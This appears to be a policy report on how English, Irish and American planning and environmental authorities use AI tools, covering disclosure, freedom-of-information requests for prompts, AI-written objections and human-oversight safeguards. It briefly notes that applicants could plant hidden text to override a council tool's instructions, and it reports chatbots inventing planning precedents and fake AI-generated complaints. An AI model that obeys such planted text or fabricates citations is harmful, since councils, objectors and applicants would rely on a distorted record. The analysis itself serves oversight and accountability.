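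Extract, the government's tool for old planning maps, has no record. Digital Land's *A note on the technology*, published when the tool was still in research sessions with councils, justifies this by stating that Extract does not "assist, supplement or automate" a decision with public effect. That is debatable, because Extract's maps determine which houses face stricter rules. PlanAssist could not use the same exemption, because it gives officers "an initial assessment they can consider when making their decision", according to *Building better planning*.

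Even a complete record would describe the tool in general terms, so a neighbour could not learn from it that the council had used PlanAssist on the application for the extension next door. Similarly, the Home Office does not tell asylum claimants that a model summarised their interviews.

The Planning Inspectorate's rule is much closer to what she needs. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires a council to declare when it has used AI to draft or substantially rewrite text, or to produce a summary or analysis. Routine spellchecking is exempt. In the declaration, the council must explain what it used AI for and how it checked the results. A council that uses a tool to summarise letters must also send the originals, because the inspector might otherwise miss material considerations that the summary left out.

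This rule covers only the Inspectorate's cases. If the council refuses the extension and the owners appeal, the inspector will receive the neighbour's letter and photograph, and the owners can learn that a model helped to write the refusal. If the council approves it, there is no appeal and the rule does not apply. The ministry could give neighbours the same protection by requiring a similar declaration in every officer's report.

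Some authorities already tell the public more than the law clearly requires. Researchers developing PlanAI, which summarises comments on local plans, held early focus groups with residents and planners. MHCLG reports that the findings guided how the Greater Cambridge planning service explains the tool to the public. In Scotland, Highland Council's policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends clear documentation and peer review when officers use AI. Barnet Council's *Privacy notices* have a general section on AI and say that a service's own notice will explain any automated processing it uses. An objector would have to know to look there, and a council might not count a draft that an officer approves as automated processing.

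English law may already require councils to publish some model-written summaries. The 2014 regulations that require officers to record their reasons for delegated decisions also require the council to publish background papers, which are documents containing facts behind the decision that the officer relied on to a material extent. If an officer read a summary instead of the letters, the summary seems to fit that description. The argument looks untested, and under the regulations the council's own officer judges which documents qualify.

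### American rules and the EPA dispute

In the United States, the main federal rule is a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which requires agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI. As PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) explains, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, public health, safety or rights.

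The words "principal basis" leave agencies some discretion. Software that decided whether the mine above the ranch needed a full environmental study would probably count as high-impact. An agency could more easily deny that a tool was high-impact if it only sorted comments or drafted the chapter on water, since staff would still write the final reasons. But either of those uses could contribute to the rancher losing her spring.

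Agencies also publish inventories of how they use AI, but some are poor. In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

The EPA dispute concerns the impact assessments themselves. In March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports whistleblowers in environmental agencies, and the Free Information Group asked the EPA for records on how it used AI to assess chemicals, including the screening tools it had applied to seven of them. According to PEER, the two groups were also investigating the use of AI in workforce monitoring.

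The only records the EPA found were its 2025 inventory of AI uses and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools". It withheld the assessments under the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies keep internal advice and discussion private before, and often after, they decide. It reported no records in 13 other categories, including general rules on AI. The groups announced their appeal on 15 September.

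The refusal is hard to justify on PEER's account, but PEER is a party to the dispute, and the EPA's full reasoning may be better than the group's account of it. The privilege covers documents that come before a decision and form part of the discussion leading to it. These assessments are final, and for tools already in use the decision has been made, although the EPA could argue that an impact assessment comes before the decision to deploy a tool. Since 2016 an agency must also reasonably foresee that release would cause harm to withhold a document under the privilege. The EPA could black out passages of frank advice and release the rest, including any test results.

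This dispute is about chemicals, but the same problem may arise with permits. PEER also criticised a draft EPA plan from April 2026 to use AI in pollution permitting, including under the Clean Water Act, for giving no detailed information on how the tools would work. If the EPA can withhold a finished impact assessment, someone challenging a discharge permit could learn from an inventory that a tool exists but not how often it fails.

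Federal agencies may not keep the records an objector would want. In August the National Archives issued guidance on when AI use creates federal records. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the guidance rejects any "one size fits all" approach. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) explains that prompts count as federal records only in narrow circumstances, and warns that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes growing concern that AI will make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

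The rancher might have a better chance, because CommentNEPA keeps a log as it sorts comments, and the log could show that her letter was filed under "grazing". But agencies usually leave drafts and internal discussion out of the administrative record, so her lawyer would have to persuade a judge that the log belonged in it.

### Asking for the logs

In 2025 New Scientist used freedom-of-information law to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked it to explain policy and suggest podcasts to appear on. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* attributes the release to his use of a government device.

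Others soon made wider requests. DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025) shows that Kyle's department refused a request for the chatbot records of all its staff. DSIT also refused a request covering government ministers. Both requests were much broader than the one that succeeded. An objector would do better to ask for the prompts, outputs and logs for a single application number.

Irish freedom of information law covers records that a public body holds or controls. *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information*, a guide by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, considers whether these could include officials' exchanges with AI tools. The answer might depend on whose account the official used. In the Aughinish case, the use of ChatGPT reached the public file because the inspector told the board about it and the minutes recorded it.

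Published examples of objectors obtaining a planning officer's prompts are hard to find, but people have begun to ask related questions. In December 2025 someone asked Barnet, later one of the first PlanAssist councils, about its plans for using AI to assess applications. Barnet Council's *AI in Planning* (2025) records questions about which tasks AI would do and whether officers would still use their own judgement. Two months later, an objector asked the same council for officers' notes on three householder applications and for confirmation that it had considered the objections, including one about a missing one-metre gap at the boundary. That request, reproduced in Barnet Council's *Internal Officer Notes / Delegated Report Notes* (2026), did not mention AI. But an objector to an AI-assisted decision might want the same information, and on a PlanAssist application the logs could provide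 part of it.

Her main problem would be time. Planning files usually count as environmental information, which councils must normally release within 20 working days. If she asked on the day of the approval, she could expect an answer after about four weeks, leaving two weeks of the six-week limit to find a lawyer and bring a claim. If the council refused, its internal review could take another 40 working days, by which time the limit would have passed.

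Once an objector brings a claim, the council owes the court a duty of candour, which means it must explain honestly how it made the decision and disclose relevant documents. That should include a model's draft that the officer signed almost unchanged. But the objector has to decide whether to risk the cost of a claim before she sees the draft. If the council published the draft with its decision, she could read it first, and would find out at once if she had no case.

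### Reasons to withhold the records

The most practical objection to publishing PlanAssist's instructions is that an applicant who knew them could write hidden text to override them. The ministry could keep the tool's defences secret, since objectors have little need of them, and still publish the instructions for summarising and assessing. Some risk would remain, because a determined applicant could also learn something from published drafts. But councils need to detect hidden text anyway, and secrecy does little to help with that.

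Suppliers also want to protect their work. Google, Faculty and the smaller companies selling planning software may have spent months refining prompts that a rival could copy in seconds. This is a fair reason to withhold some detail, but not the tool's summary of the neighbour's own letter, which reveals almost nothing about how the company built the product. Under English rules on environmental information, a council must also weigh commercial confidentiality against the public interest in disclosure. Councils would avoid many of these arguments by agreeing in the contract what they may publish.

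The EPA's argument about protected deliberation is stronger for what officials type than for what software writes. An officer who asks a model for the best case for refusal may just be testing a view, but in court the prompt could look like prejudice. Officers who expect their prompts to be quoted against them may do their thinking somewhere that leaves no record. A model's draft will not be more guarded because someone might read it. A council could release the tool's first draft with the signed report and keep the versions in between private, so that anyone could see what the officer had changed without seeing every hesitation. English law allows a council to withhold unfinished documents only if the public interest favours withholding them.

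Disclosure might also help applicants to game the tool. Farmers can test their plans in AERIUS before they apply, and this does little harm because an honest farmer can lower the result only by changing the farm. An applicant who practised against a language model might get a better recommendation by rewording the covering letter without changing the proposal. That would be a serious defect, and the council would want to know about it before applicants did. Secrecy would not prevent gaming, because a developer's agent who submits 40 applications a year can compare the results and learn what works, while a neighbour sees only one.

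## What changes when the objections are written by models too?

The neighbour could also ask a free chatbot to write her objection, or pay a specialist service to do it. The best known in England is Objector.ai, which launched at the end of 2025, according to the surveyors' magazine Land Journal. Its founders, Hannah and Paul George from Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning process when they opposed plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque.

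### What a resident gets for £45

A resident uploads a planning application to Objector, whose software scans it for grounds to object and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. If it finds a valid ground, the resident can pay £45 for a "planning objection toolkit" of letters, reports, speeches and a video, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Planning system ‘must keep pace’ with increased AI use in objections*. Objector offers a bespoke service for larger developments. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports that a rival, PlanningObjection.com, sells letters for £99.

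Objector's creators say that two AI systems work on each case and that cross-checking their results limits errors. Cross-checking should catch an appeal decision that only one system has invented. It is less likely to catch something missing from the application, because both systems start from that document. For example, the owners' drawings stop at the boundary, so neither system can find the neighbour's window in them.

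The software could still help her by explaining that loss of light counts and a fall in the value of her house doesn't, and it might lead her to the council's 45-degree test. But she has to supply the 2.1-metre measurement herself. A letter that cited the right policy but discussed light only in general terms would give the officer less information than hers, even though it would read better.

### How many such letters there are

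Councils in England report "increasing numbers" of AI-generated comments on planning applications and local plans, according to *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* from the Planning Advisory Service (PAS), which supports councils' planning departments. The guidelines give no count. In Wales, Newport City Council describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing" (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). Ceredigion has changed its complaints policy because of AI-generated complaints (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Both Welsh accounts concern general correspondence, and figures are hard to find for either.

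Official records are no better. In October 2024, someone asked the Planning Inspectorate how many uses of AI people had flagged since January in applications for consent to construct works. The Inspectorate replied, in *FOI 2024046 use of AI in applications*, that it had recorded none. It had only just begun asking people to declare AI, so this reveals almost nothing about how many used it.

Longwall's newsletter article *How AI is slowing down the planning system* includes an anecdote about an application for new homes in the English Midlands that drew more than 500 emails from one resident, all apparently written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page critique of the applicant's 35-page transport statement.

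Officials did count a much larger surge in Southern California. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District rejected rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails against them, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A public affairs consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. But Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. So AI may have played no part in the best-measured surge, and the English reports that do involve AI give no counts.

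The emails' effect is also uncertain. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the 7–5 vote, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

### Invented policies and precedents

PAS reports that some AI-generated comments contain fabricated policy or case law. According to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*, Sebastian Charles of Aardvark Planning Law has warned that AI-generated objections often contain invented precedents. The problem is probably real, since PAS works with many councils and Charles is a planning lawyer, but published examples that name both the application and the invented precedent are hard to find.

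An officer can look up a genuine appeal decision in a minute, but may need much longer to confirm that one they can't find was never issued. A committee is in a worse position, because a resident can cite an invented precedent in a three-minute speech and the councillors may vote before anyone checks it.

A false citation can also lead an officer to overlook sound evidence in the same letter. If the neighbour's chatbot invents an appeal decision and she adds her measurement below it, the officer should ignore the decision and weigh the measurement. But an officer who has noticed the invented decision may not read the rest carefully.

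### The argument over AI help

Supporters of these services argue that they make the process fairer. Applicants have long been able to hire planning consultants, while most residents could not. Land Journal calls this a clear imbalance that AI has reduced, and Hannah George says that Objector "levels the playing field". *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation, adds that such tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

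Authorities already accept AI-written text from applicants, so a stricter rule for objectors would be hard to justify. Highland Council gives an application neither more nor less weight because AI helped to write it. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* states that the method of production "is not itself material to decision-making", though long-winded AI text may make it harder for the public to engage.

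Critics reply that officers have to read and record every comment, even if it is wrong or irrelevant, so a resident can create hours of work in a few minutes. Longwall also argues that AI makes it harder to see what people are worried about, and questions the benefit of canvassing a chatbot's opinions. One resident objecting to a plan for 160 homes accidentally sent the council their whole ChatGPT conversation. After ChatGPT had drafted a letter about the resident's own concerns, the resident asked whether it could add anything else, and it suggested flood risk, heritage, community identity and the cumulative impact of development.

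An objection that a site floods still counts if it is true, even if the resident first heard of the risk from ChatGPT. But a chatbot that relies on public maps and policies will mostly repeat information the planning officer already has. Consultation is most useful when it brings in facts that only local people know, and those facts can be harder to find in a longer letter.

This matters more in larger cases. Suppose the 1,000 letters about the housing estate average 250 words each. An officer reading 250 words a minute would need about 17 hours to read them. If AI brings the average to 1,000 words, the officer would need about 67 hours. For a house extension with three letters, the reading time would rise from three minutes to twelve. The extra reading is a serious reason to have officers read summaries instead of the letters for estates and power stations, but a weak one for an extension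 with three letters. Robbie Owen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, worries particularly about the six-month examinations of national infrastructure projects, in which participants file many documents at every deadline.

An authority facing 67 hours of reading will be tempted to let a model do it. The model's summaries may then leave out points from any letter, including those written by hand. CommentNEPA did worse on longer letters, so padding could make software more likely to miss the one useful sentence.

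### Asking people to declare AI

The Planning Inspectorate lets people use AI to draft or translate comments on its cases, but asks them to include a short statement that says what they used it for and what checks they made, and takes responsibility for the content. Its sample statement comes from a resident who used AI to understand a transport assessment and draft comments on it. An earlier version of the guidance, from September 2024, also asked for the date, the tools used and a label on each affected passage.

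The declaration is compatible with the duty to consider every material point, because it shows inspectors what to check and the guidance doesn't require them to give AI-drafted arguments less weight. But the Inspectorate warns that improper use of AI could count as unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an order to pay another party's costs.

In a recent costs decision quoted by Longwall, an inspector in Wiltshire suspected that an objector had used AI without declaring it. The document cited many appeal decisions and cases, had an unusual layout and would have been a major undertaking even for an experienced consultant, and as far as he knew the objector was not a planning professional. His suspicion was reasonable, but a retired planner or a very determined resident could arouse the same suspicion without using AI. If unusually thorough work by amateurs attracts suspicion, some of them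 will decide that writing to an inspector is too risky.

This guidance does not cover the neighbour's letter to the council. Longwall proposes extending it to all planning applications. Iain Gilbey of Pinsent Masons goes further and suggests that councils accept comments only if they include a declaration about AI. Under that rule, a council could reject the only evidence of the kitchen window because its author had missed a tick-box. Councils must currently take into account any comment that arrives in time, so the government would probably have to change the rules first. Gilbey's colleague Sue Chadwick wants it to amend the order that governs how councils handle applications.

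PAS has guidelines addressed to the chatbots themselves, which councils can adapt and publish. They tell a model not to invent policy, to leave out irrelevant points such as property values, to keep comments on an application to 800–1,000 words, and to include a footer disclosing AI help. These instructions are sensible, but they work only if the chatbot reads and follows them. The instruction to include no personally identifiable information could do harm, because a cautious model might leave out an objector's illness even if it is the reason for the objection. In Wales, PEDW, which decides planning appeals, published its own advice in June, *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026).

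### Checking that the writer exists

Objections from invented people pose a different problem from those that real people write with AI. When Westminster City Council reviewed the licence of Heaven, a London nightclub, it received many AI-generated complaints by encrypted email. Its licensing committee heard evidence on whether the complainants existed and whether their claims were true, then discounted the complaints. A local businessman later admitted generating two of the emails, which led in April 2026 to the first known conviction for a false statement under the Licensing Act 2003. *Heaven nightclub*, published by 11KBW, the chambers of the club's barrister, Philip Kolvin, reports his advice that councils should refuse complaints sent by encrypted email and treat AI use as a reason for a basic check. He accepts that someone who struggles with the language might use AI innocently.

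In planning, the value of an identity check depends on what the letter contains. A claim that the writer's garden flooded in February rests on their word, so it is worth little if they do not exist. But if a letter gives the distance from a window to a boundary, an officer can measure it, whoever sent the letter. A council that discovered a false name could reasonably stop counting the letter as opposition, but it should still check the distance.

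Checks on who sent a comment can also exclude comments from real people. The Southern California authority contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had written, and three knew nothing about the emails. If the authority had treated silence as proof of fraud, it would have thrown out 167 comments without knowing who sent them. It drew no firm conclusion, and is considering a secure portal to verify that each commenter is human.

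Fake comments can help a developer as easily as an objector. In August, New Mexico's environment department changed its public comment portal after reports of fraudulent comments supporting a data centre's air quality permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

Planners interviewed in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* favour light checks, such as asking for a ZIP code, because people who fear a data leak may not comment. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, also expects stricter safeguards to discourage participation. The stakes are higher where commenting preserves the right to challenge a decision. If a portal wrongly rejected the rancher, she could lose both her comment and the chance to raise the issue of her spring in court.

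California has gone furthest in law. *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor approved on 30 September, covers several statutes, including the state's environmental review law. Under it, an AI system is not a "person" entitled to take part, and no one may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person submitted something. People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version, arguing that it created barriers without dealing with fraud. The Assembly committee then proposed the ban on impersonation and the protection for people who use AI to participate.

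Those changes make the law much fairer to people who need help writing. The limit on volume is less clear. A resident could use AI to study a 3,000-page environmental report and send forty separate corrections. Few people could do that unaided, so an agency might call it extraordinary participation even if all forty corrections were right. The law also lets agencies use software to detect AI, but a positive result would not show whether a real person sent the comment or whether it was accurate.

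### Grouping letters and limiting their length

Officers have long grouped identical letters, and the Woodland Trust, a conservation charity, tells supporters that an objection will carry more weight if it does not look like a template. Officers who group letters still meet their duty to consider material points if somebody reads what each person added. When letters share the same text, software can make this easy by comparing them word for word and showing the officer only the differences.

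AI drafting undermines the practice of grouping objection letters by matching their text. CiviClick advertises tools that write custom letters instead of repetitive ones, so a thousand people with the same complaint can send a thousand different texts. Software then has to group the letters by meaning, and that could lose a specific detail, such as a measurement of 2.1 metres in a neighbour's letter.

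Longwall suggests word limits, which the Inspectorate already uses in some cases. The neighbour could describe her kitchen window in 50 words, so a reasonable limit would not hurt her, and it would make her measurement easier to find. A limit could harm someone with many valid points about a large scheme, unless the authority allowed appendices. For the longer term, Longwall suggests asking structured questions and polling a representative group of residents. A poll would measure local opinion better than letters do, but it would probably not include the neighbour. If it did, she would still need a question that let her mention the window.

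### Who takes part without AI

The people who now speak to local government are not representative of the public. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026) uses recordings of more than 25,000 city council meetings held in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. Martin and Venugopal used software to transcribe the recordings and identify the speakers, then matched about 70% of the names to voter records. About one in a thousand registered voters spoke in a given year.

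| | People who spoke | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

Meetings with more land use and zoning items on the agenda drew substantially more members of the public. The homeownership gap is smaller than the stereotype of the objecting homeowner suggests, though the researchers could match only some voters to property records. Their data cover council meetings on every subject and exclude written comments. An earlier study of planning and zoning boards around Boston found a wider age gap, with speakers about eight years older than voters.

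The California study also tested whether making participation easier changes who takes part. During the pandemic, 96 of the cities let people speak live by phone or video, and 61 of them later stopped. Because they stopped at different times, the study could compare cities that had ended remote access with those that still had it. Ending it reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who spoke, apart from some effect on age.

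Direct evidence on whether AI help widens participation is hard to find. The remote access result suggests that an easier route may mostly bring in more people like those who already take part. But a language model helps with writing, translation and planning jargon, which may keep out different people than the need to travel does. A tenant who speaks little English gains much more from a chatbot than from a video link, but will use it only if they hear about the application in time and believe that an objection might make a difference.

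In November 2026, American voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, Sanchez (2026) suspects that residents often organised these measures because the regular planning process looked closed to them. He calls a ballot probably the most verified form of public comment, since each voter is registered and counts once. He also points out that a yes-or-no vote cannot settle noise limits or water sources. An agency also could not learn from such a vote about a spring missing from its maps.

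## Which forms of oversight keep an approval open to challenge?

Ministers' main answer to concerns about PlanAssist is that an officer reviews and signs every decision. Sign-off is one of at least eight safeguards that a council or the government could require. They apply at different stages between an objection letter and a court challenge, so a council could adopt several and still leave a stage uncovered.

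| Safeguard | Who does the work | Condition it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-off of each draft | Officer | Someone with authority considers the objection |
| Reading every submission in full | Officer | The objection reaches the decision-maker |
| Checking the report for omissions | Officer, software or both | The objection reaches the decision-maker |
| Recording a provisional view before seeing the draft | Officer | Someone with authority considers the objection |
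| Showing objectors the summary of their points | Objector | The objection reaches the decision-maker, and the objector can inspect the record |
| Auditing a random sample | Someone outside the case | The objection reaches the decision-maker, mostly in later cases |
| Limiting what the tool may do | Council or ministry | Someone with authority considers the objection |
| A fresh decision by another person | Second officer or outside body | Someone else can overturn the result |

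### Sign-off and Ben Green's objection

Sign-off is easy to require, because English law already gives the decision to an officer or a committee. It works only if the officer notices the draft's errors, and in experiments doctors and benefits caseworkers often missed errors.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail. Some of the policies restrict decisions made by a machine alone, but an agency can get round this by having a person rubber-stamp the output. Others rely on officials' freedom to overrule the tool, although most of the evidence he reviews finds that people overrule it in the wrong cases. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

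A promise of oversight does harm by reassuring people, which makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody should trust. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as its score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because judges have no reason to use scores that may not change any sentence, and scores can improve sentencing only by changing some. He argues that a court that doubted the software should have examined it.

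Oversight rules also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a faulty facial recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies that made the system blamed its users. Green replies that the chief had chosen the system and the companies had built it. PlanAssist divides responsibility in a similar way. The ministry and its suppliers decide whether the tool can read photographs, but the neighbour will complain about the officer who signed a report that doesn't mention the window.

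Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that no official can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. But an officer can compare the neighbour's letter, which is in the file, with its summary in a couple of minutes. Overseeing a summary is therefore more feasible than overseeing COMPAS, provided the officer opens the letter. Green accepts that nobody yet knows how good oversight could become, but he doubts that training and better design could fix oversight completely.

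Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, are more hopeful. They agree that oversight fails easily and can create an illusion of control, but they define it as a job that an organisation deliberately assigns to suitable people, and they judge it by whether it reduces harm. In their framework, someone reviews each output, someone else watches for patterns of error across many cases and can have the tool redesigned, and compliance staff enforce legal duties. The government's promise about PlanAssist covers the officer who reviews each draft, but the government has published much less about who will look for patterns of error.

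*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites earlier work which holds that people oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access (knowledge of the relevant facts), self-control and fitting intentions. An officer with a PlanAssist draft has causal power, because they can refuse the application, and most officers presumably mean well. But an officer who has read only the summary lacks epistemic access, because they do not know that the window exists.

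### What the law counts as human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the British rules on automated decisions about people, with full effect from 5 February 2026. Previously, an organisation could let software alone make a decision with significant effects only in specific circumstances. Now it generally can, provided it tells the person about the decision, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change removed an existing right for all decisions that do not use such information.

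People get these protections only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, sets out what counts as meaningful. The person involved should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. They should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record what they did.

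An officer who approved drafts after ten seconds would fail this test, but one who carefully considered all the material the draft was based on might pass without seeing the 2.1-metre measurement, because the tool had dropped it before writing the draft.

The Act may not protect the neighbour, because it covers people on whom a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO's draft treats approving or refusing a permit as a legal effect, but this suggests protection for the owners, since a permission changes what they may build and leaves her legal rights as they were. She would have to argue that a dark kitchen is a similarly significant effect, and that the council had made a decision about her, when it would say that the decision was about a building. Even if she won that argument, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) allows an organisation a month to respond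 to a challenge, and two more if the request is complex, so the response could come after her six-week time limit for judicial review.

Under these rules, the objector gains rights only if the officer's involvement was not meaningful, which she cannot see from outside. Organisations also have a reason to call their tools advisory. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many describe their systems as "decision support", which takes them outside the rules. It cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but the figure is self-reported and does not show what the checks caught. delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025), written for Open Rights Group, urged Parliament to extend the rights to partly automated decisions. That would have covered PlanAssist much more clearly, but the Act kept the narrower scope.

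Ministers can also change the test by making regulations under the Act that declare whether a type of decision has meaningful human involvement. The details are not yet settled. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, and a statutory code of practice is due to follow.

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, having a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to systems in that category. An Irish planning tool probably falls outside it anyway, because planning and environmental permits are not among the areas covered by the relevant annex. Those areas, as listed by the law firm Arthur Cox, include employment, education, essential services, policing, migration and the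 administration of justice.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe the nearest entry in Annex III as covering people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. Permission to build an extension or to raise a red mud store does not naturally fit that description. Even for listed uses, Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for some systems that do not materially influence a decision's outcome, which the supplier of a summarising tool would probably invoke. Cooley reports that a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 also extended the deadlines, so the duties for listed uses now start on 2 December 2027.

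Irish applicants may get more help from EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A model's recommendation might count too if officers nearly always followed it. An objector would still have to show that the decision was about her.

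Professional bodies have added little that an objector could rely on. The RTPI, the planners' institute, issued practice advice in March 2025 that left members to decide how, when and whether to use AI. RICS, the surveyors' institute, has had a binding AI standard for its members and regulated firms since 9 March 2026, but *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) describes it as setting requirements without technical detail. A surveyor advising a developer may work under firmer rules on AI than the officer who assesses the application.

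In *Beyond the hype*, Schramm (2026) says practitioners of American environmental review should not use AI unless they can explain how it generated the output, verify the sources independently and defend the result in a public record. Taken literally, the first condition would rule out language models, because nobody can fully explain how one produces a sentence. The condition is workable if "explain" means keeping the instructions, the source documents and the unedited draft.

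### Getting the letter in front of the officer

A council could require officers to read every submission in full before they sign. The planners in Cambridge and the Home Office already promise something like this, but it is hard to do for a proposal like the estate, where the letters take about 17 hours to read. It is also hard to enforce, even with a log of which letters an officer opened. For large cases, highlighting the originals, which worked well in the experiment with law students, may be an easier way to keep officers using them.

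Urbanist Architecture recommends a check for omissions, which starts with the letters and compares them with the report. The practice warns that a summary might favour polished wording over a valid but badly expressed concern, so the check may most help the people who write least fluently. Software could do the first pass by listing every fact in each letter, with the words that state it, and marking the facts that the report does not address.

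Suppose this check did as well on 1,000 summaries, 90 of which left something out, as Fox and colleagues' better method did on medical notes. It would flag about 33 of the 90 faulty summaries (37%) and about 55 of the other 910 (6%). An officer who read the letters behind those 88 summaries would find about 33 faults, compared with about eight from 88 letters chosen at random. The check would miss the other 57 faulty summaries, and the officer might trust them more because they had passed.

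Officers could also write down a provisional view before they see the draft, so that it doesn't sway their initial judgement. For the extension, a one-line note might read, "Crosses the 45-degree line from the only kitchen window. Ask for a smaller scheme." Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, thinks this one promising and cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice after first committing to their own answer.

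The practice might fade, because in one of those experiments, published by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, the designs that did most to stop people relying on wrong advice were also the ones people liked least. An officer with a long queue could write "acceptable in principle" on every file and move on. The order matters too, because an officer who writes the note from the owners' drawings alone, before reading the letters, will commit to a view of the case that leaves out the window.

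A dated note would help an objector even if it did not change the officer's mind. If the note mentioned the window, she would know that somebody had considered it. If it recommended a smaller scheme but the signed report did not, a judge could reasonably ask why.

Objectors can do some of the checking themselves, as they already can in Greater Cambridge. They can correct the software's summary on the online form as they comment, which adds nothing to the timetable. Figures on how many people make changes are hard to find. Some will approve a summary without noticing what is missing, as some officers do, and people who write by post will not see one. Objectors also check their summaries before the software merges similar points, so they cannot catch what is lost in the merging.

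A council could therefore repeat the step with the draft report, by sending each objector a link to the paragraph that deals with their point. An objector who found no such paragraph could reply before the decision. This resembles what American agencies did for decades when they answered comments in a final environmental impact statement. Replies would need a deadline, and five working days would be short but usable. Those days and the 21 days for comments would together use up all of the government's four-week target for a householder application.

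### How many summaries should an audit check?

In an audit, someone who did not work on the cases compares a random sample of the summaries with the letters they summarise. The size of the sample determines what the audit can find.

Suppose 9% of a council's 1,000 summaries are faulty, the share that specialists removed during the Home Office's asylum pilot. If the council checked about 0.3% of them, as the Home Office later did, it would check three. The chance that three randomly chosen summaries are all sound is 0.91³, or about 75%, so the audit would have only about a 25% chance of finding any fault. The council would need to check 32 summaries to have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty summary (1 − 0.91³²).

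| Share of summaries that are faulty | Chance that three checks find a fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 9% | 25% | 32 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

As with the asylum checks, the number of summaries checked matters far more than the share, so a rule that sets a percentage makes little sense. Checking 0.3% gives the Home Office roughly 200 cases, which is plenty to detect a 9% fault rate, but it gives the council only three, which is too few.

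The table's figures also depend on the auditor catching every fault. If auditors noticed only half of the omissions, as reviewers of medical notes did with the source beside them, a 9% fault rate would look like 4.5%, and the council would need about 65 checks. Measuring the fault rate takes more checks than finding a single fault. To estimate a rate of 9% to within three percentage points, an auditor would need to check about 350 summaries from a large set.

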